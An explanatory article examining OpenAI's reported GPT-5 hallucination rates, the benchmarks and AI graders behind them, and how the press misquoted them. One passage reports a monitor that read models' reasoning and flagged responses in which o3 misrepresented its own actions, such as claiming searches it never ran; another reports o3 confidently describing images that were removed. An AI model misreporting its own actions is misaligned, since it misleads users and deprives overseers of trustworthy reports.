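# GPT-5's hallucination rates as reported by OpenAI, and why self-reported figures need checking

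## What OpenAI announced about GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 is a family of language models that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and made the default in ChatGPT, its chatbot. OpenAI presented it as better than its earlier models at coding, mathematics, writing and health questions, and far less prone to factual error. It supported the claim about errors with figures from tests it had put together, run and graded itself. Two of these figures, reductions of 45% and 80%, were widely reported in the press. Their meaning depends on which GPT-5 model OpenAI tested, which questions it used, and what it counted as an error.

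### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a large-scale model that learns from language data to predict or generate text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), posted the month after the launch, points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. The model learns patterns, which are enough for spelling and closing brackets but don't help with a stranger's birthday. OpenAI compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but even an advanced one can't learn to work out an animal's birthday from its picture.

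*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, turns the comparison into a proof. It starts with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can be used for this by checking whether the probability it assigns to a statement is above some threshold. The paper shows that the rate of errors in text a model generates is at least roughly twice the rate of mistakes it makes in sorting. The bound is approximate because it includes two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% wrong, even if the text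 itself contains no mistakes.

Developers then train the model further, often to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because of how the field scores its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will guess. Declining to answer is called abstention, and how a test treats it can change which of two models ranks higher.

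*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) mentions another explanation for hallucinations, which is that the human raters whose preferences guide later training tend to favour answers that agree with them. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can always abstain. Much of this disagreement seems to be about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, so declining to answer can count as one even though the model has said nothing false.

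### What the word "hallucination" covers

A hallucination here means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The simplest kind is a factual error about the world. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Another kind of hallucination is the invented source. When asked for the title of the same man's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a plausible but wrong title. An analysis by Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI suggests that at least tens of thousands of scholarly publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI.

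A model can also hallucinate by making claims that a user's document doesn't support, such as adding a deadline to a summary of a contract that contains none. Such a claim counts as unsupported even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or outside reality. Their example of the first kind is miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the correct number is 1.

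A model can do well on one kind of hallucination and badly on another. OpenAI's headline figures for GPT-5 all concern facts about the world, and include no rate for invented references or for errors in summaries of a supplied text.

### Several models behind one name

*Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a slower model that reasons before it answers, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the question needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continues to train the router on signals from use, including when users switch models manually. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over.

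OpenAI's technical names are gpt-5-main for the fast model and gpt-5-thinking for the reasoning model, written here as GPT-5 Main and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Main replaced GPT-4o, until then the everyday ChatGPT model, and GPT-5 Thinking replaced o3, a reasoning model. At launch, OpenAI compared each new model with the one it replaced, so the 45% figure is for GPT-5 Main against GPT-4o and the 80% figure is for GPT-5 Thinking against o3.

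ChatGPT users got a mixture of Main and Thinking that depended on the router. In the API, which lets other programs call the model, "gpt-5" meant the reasoning model alone, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explained on the same day. An outside tester who reports a result for "GPT-5" may therefore have tested any of several systems. Afridi and colleagues argue more generally that routing and tools make it harder to separate the model from the deployed product.

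### The three launch claims and where they came from

OpenAI put the details of its tests in a system card, a document that reports a developer's safety and reliability tests of a model at release. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, they include the system's intended use, evaluation results and known weaknesses, and several major developers publish them. System cards can change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a later model, on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later.

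Readers need four more terms to understand what OpenAI reported about GPT-5. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. The grader decides whether an answer is right, and in these tests it is another AI model. Browsing is the model's ability to search the web while answering, which testers can switch on or off. In this literature, a claim is a single checkable statement within a longer answer, so "born in Leeds in 1931" contains two claims, the place and the year.

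The launch post and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) together give the following picture.

| OpenAI's wording at launch | Models compared | Questions | Browsing | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "~45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT‑4o" | GPT-5 Main against GPT-4o | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | On | Answers with at least one major error |
| "~80% less likely to contain a factual error than OpenAI o3" | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use | On | Answers with at least one major error |
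| "about six times fewer" hallucinations than o3 | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | LongFact and FActScore, two public benchmarks that call for long factual answers | Tested both on and off | Wrong claims as a share of all claims |

OpenAI rounded 44% and 78% to 45% and 80%, which is harmless, but its omission of the word "major" matters more. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote of answers that contain "a factual error", but it had counted only answers with at least one *major* factual error. An answer with only minor errors would not have counted against the model. When OpenAI checked individual claims and included minor errors, the improvement on the same ChatGPT prompts was smaller, at 26% for GPT-5 Main and 65% for GPT-5 Thinking.

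OpenAI described the comparison on LongFact and FActScore in three ways on the same day. The launch post reported about six times fewer hallucinations, the system card reported "over 5 times fewer factual errors", and the post for developers reported "~80% fewer factual errors" with search off. These figures are compatible, because "five times fewer" usually means one fifth as many, a cut of 80%, and "six times fewer" means a cut of 83%. But two separate figures of about 80% were in circulation from launch day. One was for whole answers to ChatGPT-style prompts with web search, and the other was for single claims in long answers without it. Anyone who quotes "80% fewer errors" without naming the test could mean either.

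The system card also reported a much smaller improvement that OpenAI did not lead with. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for o3, when neither model had web access. OpenAI called this gain "slight".

The launch post also reported a test of what OpenAI called honesty. OpenAI removed the images from a benchmark of questions about charts and found that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with thinking. Such answers are surely hallucinations by the definition above, but OpenAI classed them as deception and reported them separately from its hallucination rates, so none of the three launch claims includes them.

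### Relative and absolute figures

All three claims are relative, giving the size of a drop but not the rate it started from. An 80% drop in answers with serious errors could mean a fall from 50 in every 100 to 10, or from 5 in every 100 to 1. The first would mean 40 fewer bad answers per hundred, but the new model would still be too unreliable to use unchecked for most purposes. The second would mean only four fewer, because the older model was already fairly good.

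A relative figure is a fair way to describe progress between two models that took the same test, but it doesn't show how often to expect an error, which is what most people want to know. OpenAI also published the absolute rates in a system card chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The "~80%" was a fall from 22.0% to 4.8% in the share of answers with a major factual error, and the "~45%" was a fall from 20.6% to 11.6%. So by OpenAI's own count, roughly one in nine answers from the fast model still had a major factual error with web search on. In its post for developers, OpenAI advised them to verify GPT-5's work when the stakes are high, and in its September post it acknowledged that hallucinations "still occur".

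### How the press repeated the figures

Most launch-day coverage repeated the numbers and attributed them to OpenAI. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*, for example, quoted all three nearly word for word. The AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, left the percentages out of its summary and described a "markedly lower hallucination rate".

Writers who paraphrased OpenAI's figures tended to introduce errors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025) reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer errors than GPT-4o and that thinking "further reduced" this by about 80%, which implies that the second cut applied to the errors left after the first. That would leave GPT-5 Thinking with about 11% of GPT-4o's errors, but OpenAI's measurements put it nearer 23%. In Fortune, Sternlicht (2025), in *Here's everything in GPT-5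 that's new and different*, gave both percentages correctly but added, citing the news site Mashable, that GPT-5 would still hallucinate "one out of every 10 times on common tasks". This was based on an error rate of 9.6% of *claims*, and an answer usually makes several claims, so it isn't the share of answers that contain an error. *GPT-5 Is Here*, from the commentary newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, printed "26% smaller" next to the rates 11.6% and 20.6%, which differ by 44%, because the 26% reduction was for individual claims and the two rates were for whole answers.

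Mashable's article, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), was among the more careful ones published that day because it compared the absolute rates of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. A month later, Nature also gave absolute rates, for LongFact. According to an excerpt in Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, with browsing on, GPT-5 was wrong on 0.8% of claims about people or places, against 5.1% for o3. Nature also sought the opinion of Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who called OpenAI's progress "small steps that are good" but thought that GPT still said "I don't know" too rarely, according to UC Irvine's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025). Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* was harsher and cited a Reddit user's run of false answers to challenge OpenAI's claim.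 Such an anecdote proves that errors still happened, which OpenAI had never denied, but not whether they had become rarer.

The rates above describe the GPT-5 models of August 2025, which are now several generations old. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

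## The tests on ChatGPT conversations and health questions

The 45% and 80% reductions come from a single test, in which OpenAI had four of its models answer the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT. This test is the closest to ordinary use of the product among the accuracy tests OpenAI reported at launch, but OpenAI's description omits details an outsider would need to repeat it. A separate test on difficult health conversations showed a larger reduction, from 12.9% to 1.6%.

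### How the ChatGPT test worked

OpenAI first tested GPT-5 Thinking, o3, GPT-5 Main and GPT-4o on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", meaning conversations in the live product. In its launch post, OpenAI said the prompts were anonymous. The models answered with browsing on, the default in ChatGPT.

The rates from this test don't apply to the many programs that call the model through the API without web search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports errors in 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to ChatGPT queries with search on and 12.0% with search off.

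An AI grader with its own web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for errors, which it classed as minor or major. When people independently checked claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

OpenAI calculated two error rates from the grader's verdicts. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims that contain a minor or major error. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error.

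The two rates can differ even when every error is major. Suppose two models each write ten answers of eight claims, and each model gets eight of its 80 claims wrong. Both have a claim-level rate of 10%, but the response-level rate is 80% if the errors are in eight different answers and 10% if they are all in one.

OpenAI also reported how many correct claims the average answer contained. This is a useful check, because a model can reduce its errors simply by saying less. OpenAI published all three measures in one chart:

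| Model | Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

### Where the 45% and 80% come from

The launch post's headline reductions of 45% and 80% are rounded figures from the column on major errors. In that column, GPT-5 Main's rate is 11.6%, which is 44% lower than GPT-4o's 20.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking's rate is 4.8%, which is 78% lower than o3's 22.0%. The claim-level reductions are smaller, at 26% and 65%.

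GPT-5 Thinking's two rates, 4.5% and 4.8%, are close only by coincidence. Claim-level rates are normally "far lower" than response-level rates, as OpenAI wrote in December 2025 in a note to its GPT-5.2 results. The two are close here because OpenAI counted minor errors in the claim-level rate but not in the response-level rate.

### How many answers contained any error at all

OpenAI did not report the share of answers with an error of any severity, though most readers would take "less likely to contain a factual error" to refer to that share. The published averages limit what that share could be.

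GPT-5 Thinking's answers contained 7.2 correct claims on average. If 4.5% of its claims were wrong, the average answer contained about 7.5 claims (7.2 ÷ 0.955), of which about 0.34 were wrong. That is roughly one wrong claim for every three answers.

The share of answers with an error depends on how the wrong claims were distributed. If no answer had more than one, about 34% of answers contained an error. If all the wrong claims were in the answers that had a major error, the share was 4.8%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, but the low end is hard to believe because each faulty answer would have to contain about seven wrong claims.

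The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Possible share of answers with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.5 | 0.34 | 4.8% to 34% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 1.12 | 22.0% to 100% |
| GPT-5 Main | 6.5 | 0.63 | 11.6% to 63% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 1.01 | 20.6% to 100% |

The published figures give no useful upper limit for the older models, because those models averaged at least one wrong claim per answer. The ranges also overlap, so the figures can't confirm the launch claims as worded. They make an improvement very likely but don't show how large it is.

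If every answer were of average length and each claim had the same chance of being wrong, regardless of the others, roughly 29% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers would contain at least one error, compared with 70% of o3's, a reduction of 58%. The shares would be 48% for GPT-5 Main and 66% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 27%. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the dates and the career wrong too. The true shares are therefore probably lower, and the reductions could be larger or smaller.

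These numbers are all approximations from rounded averages. They also depend on the assumptions that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers before calculating the error rate, and that the grader marked every claim either right or wrong. In another of its launch tests, OpenAI let the grader mark a claim "unsure". If it did the same here, the average answer contained somewhat more claims, and somewhat more wrong claims, than the table shows.

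### The new models also made fewer claims

GPT-5 Main made about 38% fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, while the share of its claims that were wrong was 26% lower. The first drop is larger because GPT-5 Main also made fewer claims overall, about 6.5 per answer against 7.8. If it had made as many claims as GPT-4o at its own error rate, it would have averaged about 0.75 wrong claims per answer instead of 0.63.

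Some of the 44% fall in answers with a major error is therefore probably due to answers containing fewer claims. Users also got 13% fewer correct claims. GPT-5 Main may have cut padding or left out facts that people wanted, and we can't tell which from a count of claims.

This matters less for GPT-5 Thinking. It gave 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 7.7 for o3. If its answers had been as long as o3's, it would still have averaged only about 0.40 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.12 for o3. Most of its improvement came from getting a larger share of its claims right.

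GPT-5 Thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer than o3, which doesn't fully explain the headline figure of 78% fewer answers with a major error. Either a smaller share of its errors were major, or its major errors were concentrated in fewer answers, but OpenAI's figures don't show which.

### What OpenAI left out of its description

The system card's section on hallucinations doesn't include the prompts, their number, the mix of topics, or the rule that separates a minor error from a major one.

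The missing rule affects the headline figures most directly. If each of GPT-5 Thinking's bad answers had exactly one major error, major errors would make up only about a seventh of its wrong claims. Moving the line between major and minor errors slightly could then change the response-level rate a lot. It isn't obvious where that line should go. A date wrong by one year is a small error in an answer about when a museum opened, but it could be costly in an answer about a tax deadline. A grader might judge severity by how far a claim is from the truth or by how much harm it could do, and the two approaches would sort the same errors differently.

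The number of prompts matters because 4.8% of 200 answers is about ten answers, while 4.8% of 20,000 is 960. A rate based on ten answers could easily change with a new set of prompts. OpenAI gave no margins of error that would let readers judge how much.

OpenAI also uses the word "representative" loosely. In the same system card, it described another set of conversations, used to test for forbidden content, as "representative of production data", but explained that it had designed the set to be more challenging. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, OpenAI warned that error rates on that set "are not representative of average production traffic". The word therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI drew the hallucination prompts at random. OpenAI may have selected for questions with factual answers, though nothing suggests that it made the prompts harder or easier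 than usual.

Such a selection would change the results. People also ask ChatGPT for poems, code and rewritten emails, and the answers may contain no checkable facts. Answers like these can't contain a major factual error, so including them would lower the response-level rate without making the model more reliable on factual questions.

It is also unclear whether the models saw whole conversations or single prompts. OpenAI was more specific in the GPT-5.5 system card about a later test for forbidden content. It said it took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5's hallucination test, the models may have been continuing conversations that already contained another model's mistakes.

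A good average across topics could hide poor results in law or medicine. OpenAI partly addressed this in December 2025, when it ran a similar test on GPT-5.2 and used an AI classifier to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. It reported a hallucination rate below 1% in each area with browsing on. For GPT-5, it had given only the overall rates. The hallucination section of the December card still didn't include the prompts, how many there were, or how OpenAI distinguished minor from major errors.

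### A different count on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's launch documents also report a figure of 4.8% for a different measure, an estimate of how often o3 deceived users. OpenAI defined deception as a model misrepresenting its own reasoning or actions. A monitor read the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

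On a set of conversations that OpenAI had already labeled, an estimated 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The monitor did not check facts about the world. Claiming to have run a search that never happened is deceptive even if the answer is correct, whereas an honest mistake about a date is only a factual error. Some responses may be both deceptive and factually wrong, so the 2.1% deception figure can't simply be added to GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8% rate of major errors.

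### Hallucinations in health conversations

OpenAI's health figures come from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that the company released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes how it works. The tested model replies to the user's last message. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as facts it should include or jargon it should avoid. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The project involved 262 physicians.

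Two smaller sets accompany the full benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench Hard as 1,000 especially difficult cases and HealthBench Consensus as a set with highly validated criteria. To measure hallucination, OpenAI used relevant examples that belong to both sets. At least two physicians had validated each example.

The table lists the error rates from OpenAI's chart beside the models' overall scores on HealthBench Hard. Lower error rates and higher scores are better.

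| Model | Hallucination error rate | Overall score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 3.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 Main | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 0.0% |

OpenAI correctly described GPT-5 Thinking's rate of 1.6% as an eightfold reduction from o3's 12.9%. The reduction from o1, an older reasoning model with a rate of 11.1%, was about sevenfold. GPT-5 Main's rate was less than a quarter of GPT-4o's. Even GPT-5 Thinking Mini, the smaller version of the reasoning model, did far better than o3.

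A hallucination rate is a poor measure of an answer's quality, because a reply can avoid false statements and still leave out a warning the patient needs. GPT-5 Main hallucinated much less than o3 but had a lower overall score on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest of the five models but still earned fewer than half of the available points.

The 1.6% also measures something different from the 4.5% and 4.8% in the ChatGPT test. OpenAI calculated it by averaging the relevant error rates, which the HealthBench paper reports separately. It is not a share of all the model's claims or of answers with a major error. In HealthBench, a false statement counts only if it causes the reply to fail one of the physicians' criteria, whereas the grader in the ChatGPT test looked for errors anywhere in the answer. So the lower health figure doesn't show that GPT-5 Thinking was more reliable on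 medical questions than on others.

The 1.6% figure may also depend on very few failures. The examples all come from the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, and only some of those qualify. If OpenAI graded one reply per conversation on a single criterion, 1.6% would mean at most 16 failed replies.

HealthBench is easier for outsiders to check than the ChatGPT test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made the benchmark's data and methods public, so other researchers can give a model the same conversations and grade the replies themselves.

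## Long answers checked claim by claim

OpenAI's third launch claim, that GPT-5 Thinking hallucinates about six times less than o3, is easier to check than its figures for ChatGPT conversations, because the questions come from two public benchmarks of long answers, FActScore and LongFact, and OpenAI published the instructions it gave the grader. GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer errors on these questions than o3, but so did the older GPT-4o.

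### FActScore and its biographies

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against a trusted source. An answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average score of the answers it gives, excluding refusals.

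Min and colleagues used biographies, which contain many specific, checkable statements. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the name. Annotators split the answers into facts, and other annotators used English Wikipedia to mark each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

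Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the team built an automatic version in which a language model retrieves passages from Wikipedia and judges each fact. The best variant for each model came within two percentage points of the human score, and the team used the method to compare 12 models on biographies of 500 more people.

### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their LongFact question set has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026). A language model wrote the questions, some about a specific object, such as a person or place, and others about a broad concept. OpenAI reported results for the two groups separately, as LongFact-Objects and LongFact-Concepts. According to *FactAlign* (2024), each prompt in the original procedure also ends by asking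 for as many details and examples as possible. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept that request.

Wei and colleagues built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, to check the answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HALLUHARD* how it works. A language model extracts self-contained claims from an answer. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues think this works well for facts found in encyclopedias. But SAFE uses only search snippets, not whole pages, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

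Wei and colleagues also wanted to reward answers that give enough information. Nobody can list everything a perfect long answer would contain, so, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they set a number K of correct facts beyond which the reader doesn't need more. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported claims, the formulas are:

- Precision = S ÷ (S + N)
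- Recall@K = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K), or 0 if S is 0

An answer must be both accurate and detailed to get a high F1@K, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. With K = 100, the value in *FactAlign*, an answer with ten claims, all correct, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1@100 is about 0.18. An answer with 100 claims, ten of them wrong, scores 0.9.

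### How OpenAI checked the claims

OpenAI kept the questions but replaced the checking methods, and it reported only the share of wrong claims, not F1@K. It used o3 as the grader, which was also one of the models tested. An appendix to the system card contains the two prompts OpenAI gave o3.

With the first prompt, o3 lists the factual claims in an answer. It has to write each claim as a self-contained sentence, list repeated claims once, and skip fiction and anything irrelevant to the question. A claim is relevant if its subject appears in the question or is related to something that does.

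With the second prompt, o3 sees the question and the full answer, and checks the claims in groups of ten. It may make up to three web searches per claim. It then marks each claim true, false or "unsure", using "unsure" when the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive. If a claim is false only because the first step misstated the answer, o3 should not count it as an error.

For answers written without browsing, OpenAI added a line to each prompt to make o3 disregard any statement that no reliable information on a topic exists online, even if the statement was false. A model without web access may write such statements.

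Suppose a model writes this about an invented engineer:

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish civil engineer, born in Uppsala in 1908. She designed the Norrvik Bridge, which opened in 1954, and later taught at Lund University. She won a national engineering prize in 1956, kept bees, and died in Gothenburg in 1987.

In the first step, o3 might list 12 claims: that she was Swedish, that she was a civil engineer, her place of birth, her year of birth, that she designed the bridge, the year it opened, the teaching post, the prize, the year of the prize, the bees, her place of death and her year of death. It would then check the first ten together and the last two in a second group. If it found that the bridge opened in 1957, found nothing about bees in three searches and confirmed the rest, it would mark the opening year false, the claim about bees unsure and the other ten true.

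The error rate now depends on what happens to the bees:

| Treatment of the "unsure" claim | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the total but isn't an error | 1 of 12 | 8.3% |
| It drops out of the total | 1 of 11 | 9.1% |
| It counts as an error | 2 of 12 | 16.7% |

The system card doesn't specify which rule OpenAI used. In its post for developers, OpenAI defined the rate as the fraction of "factually incorrect claims", which suggests that it didn't count "unsure" claims as errors but doesn't show whether it included them in the total number of claims. The choice could matter a lot for a model with few false claims. If o3 marked 1% of a model's claims false and was unsure about another 2%, counting both as errors would raise the rate from 1% to 3%.

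The original FActScore rule is stricter. If Wikipedia doesn't mention Lindqvist's bees, the claim is unsupported and lowers the score. An invented detail that no web page mentions is hard to refute, so OpenAI's method probably catches fewer of these. But o3 could confirm true claims that Wikipedia omits. For both reasons, GPT-5 Thinking's error rates can't be compared directly with the scores from 2023.

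The error rate also depends on how o3 divides an answer into claims. In OpenAI's example, a president's first and last years in office form a single claim. If o3 likewise counted the place and year of Lindqvist's birth as one claim, and the place and year of death as another, it would list 10 claims instead of 12, and one error would give a rate of 10%.

### Results with and without browsing

The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, taken from two charts OpenAI published, one for models with web access and one for models without it. GPT-5 Thinking Nano is the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model, and GPT-5 Thinking Mini replaced o4-mini.

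| Model | Concepts, browsing on | Objects, browsing on | FActScore, browsing on | Concepts, browsing off | Objects, browsing off | FActScore, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Nano | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
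| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 Main | not shown | not shown | not shown | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | not shown | not shown | not shown | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The charts use a legend instead of labeling each bar. In the chart of results without browsing, similar figures in the post for developers confirm which bar belongs to each of the five reasoning models. For GPT-5 Main and GPT-4o, identifying the bars depends on the order of the legend.

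These figures support the launch claim. In all six comparisons, o3's rate was 5.4 to 6.5 times GPT-5 Thinking's. The absolute difference is largest for biographies written without browsing. In a biography of 40 claims, o3 would make nearly ten errors on average and GPT-5 Thinking about one and a half.

Without browsing, GPT-4o had a slightly lower error rate than GPT-5 Thinking on both LongFact sets (0.9% against 1.1% for concepts, and 1.1% against 1.4% for objects), but a higher one on FActScore (5.6% against 3.7%). The large drop is therefore relative to o3, and much of it disappears if GPT-4o is the baseline.

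GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 Thinking on LongFact is so small that it seems safest to treat the two as level. OpenAI gave no margins of error, and its post for developers, published on the same day, has slightly different results for the same benchmarks without search. It gives GPT-5 Thinking 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.8%, and o3 5.2%, 6.8% and 23.5%. OpenAI didn't explain the differences, which could come from the models' settings or from ordinary variation between runs.

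GPT-5 Main did worse than GPT-4o on two of the three benchmarks. On LongFact-Objects, 1.3% of its claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% of GPT-4o's, and on FActScore the rates were 6.9% and 5.6%. It did better only on LongFact-Concepts, by 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's written account of these tests covers only the reasoning models, so this result appears only in the chart. On ChatGPT prompts with browsing on, GPT-5 Main made fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o. Web access or the kind of question may explain the difference, but OpenAI didn't publish results for either model on these benchmarks with browsing on.

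Some of the errors without browsing may be outdated facts rather than made-up ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies LongFact as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because it compares answers with the world rather than with the model's training data. Its example is a model trained before the 2024 Olympics that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, which is now wrong but matches the training data. OpenAI's extra instructions for answers without browsing make no exception for such errors.

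### Short answers and missing facts

An error rate of this kind measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are right, but not completeness. A model can therefore do well by writing little and leaving out anything doubtful. Min and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of FActScore, giving the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

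They also found that accuracy falls toward the end of an answer. Models tend to begin with well-known facts such as nationality and profession, and early mistakes can lead to later ones. A model that stops sooner therefore tends to make fewer errors per claim, as well as fewer overall.

Models with similar precision can differ greatly in how much they write. In the larger comparison by Min and colleagues, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had comparable FActScores, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer less often. The team recommended publishing the number of facts and the share of refusals beside every FActScore. OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 include neither, and OpenAI does not explain how it treats an answer that contains no claims.

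*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited academic references from ten models. GPT-5-mini, the smaller reasoning model in the API, had the lowest rate of invented citations, at 11.4%, compared with 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 citations in response to the same prompts that drew 7,824 from GPT-4o-mini. The percentages alone don't show that the older model supplied more real references, 4,282 against 3,149, along with almost nine times as many fake ones. Most people would probably still prefer the newer model's list, since a fake reference wastes time and can end up in print.

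Training for factual accuracy can also make models say less. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five published training methods on one small Llama model. One method, designed for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word. There is no sign that GPT-5 Thinking's answers shrank nearly this much. On ChatGPT prompts, it gave only slightly fewer correct claims per answer than o3. But those prompts differ from the questions in FActScore and LongFact, and OpenAI published no such count for either benchmark.

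A model can also lower its error rate by adding safe facts that nobody asked for. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims cut measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. OpenAI guarded against this by having o3 skip irrelevant claims, but OpenAI's definition of relevance is loose. In a biography, true statements about the person's home town might well count as relevant, because the town is related to the person.

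F1@K would have given readers some idea of completeness, but researchers disagree about how good a measure it is. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that a single K for a whole set of questions doesn't reflect how much there is to say about each, and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that no list of separate facts can capture a complete answer. If someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, two good answers may name entirely different dishes. In an account of how an object was invented, the order matters as well as the facts. The number of supported claims would still have been enough to show whether GPT-5 Thinking wrote less than o3.

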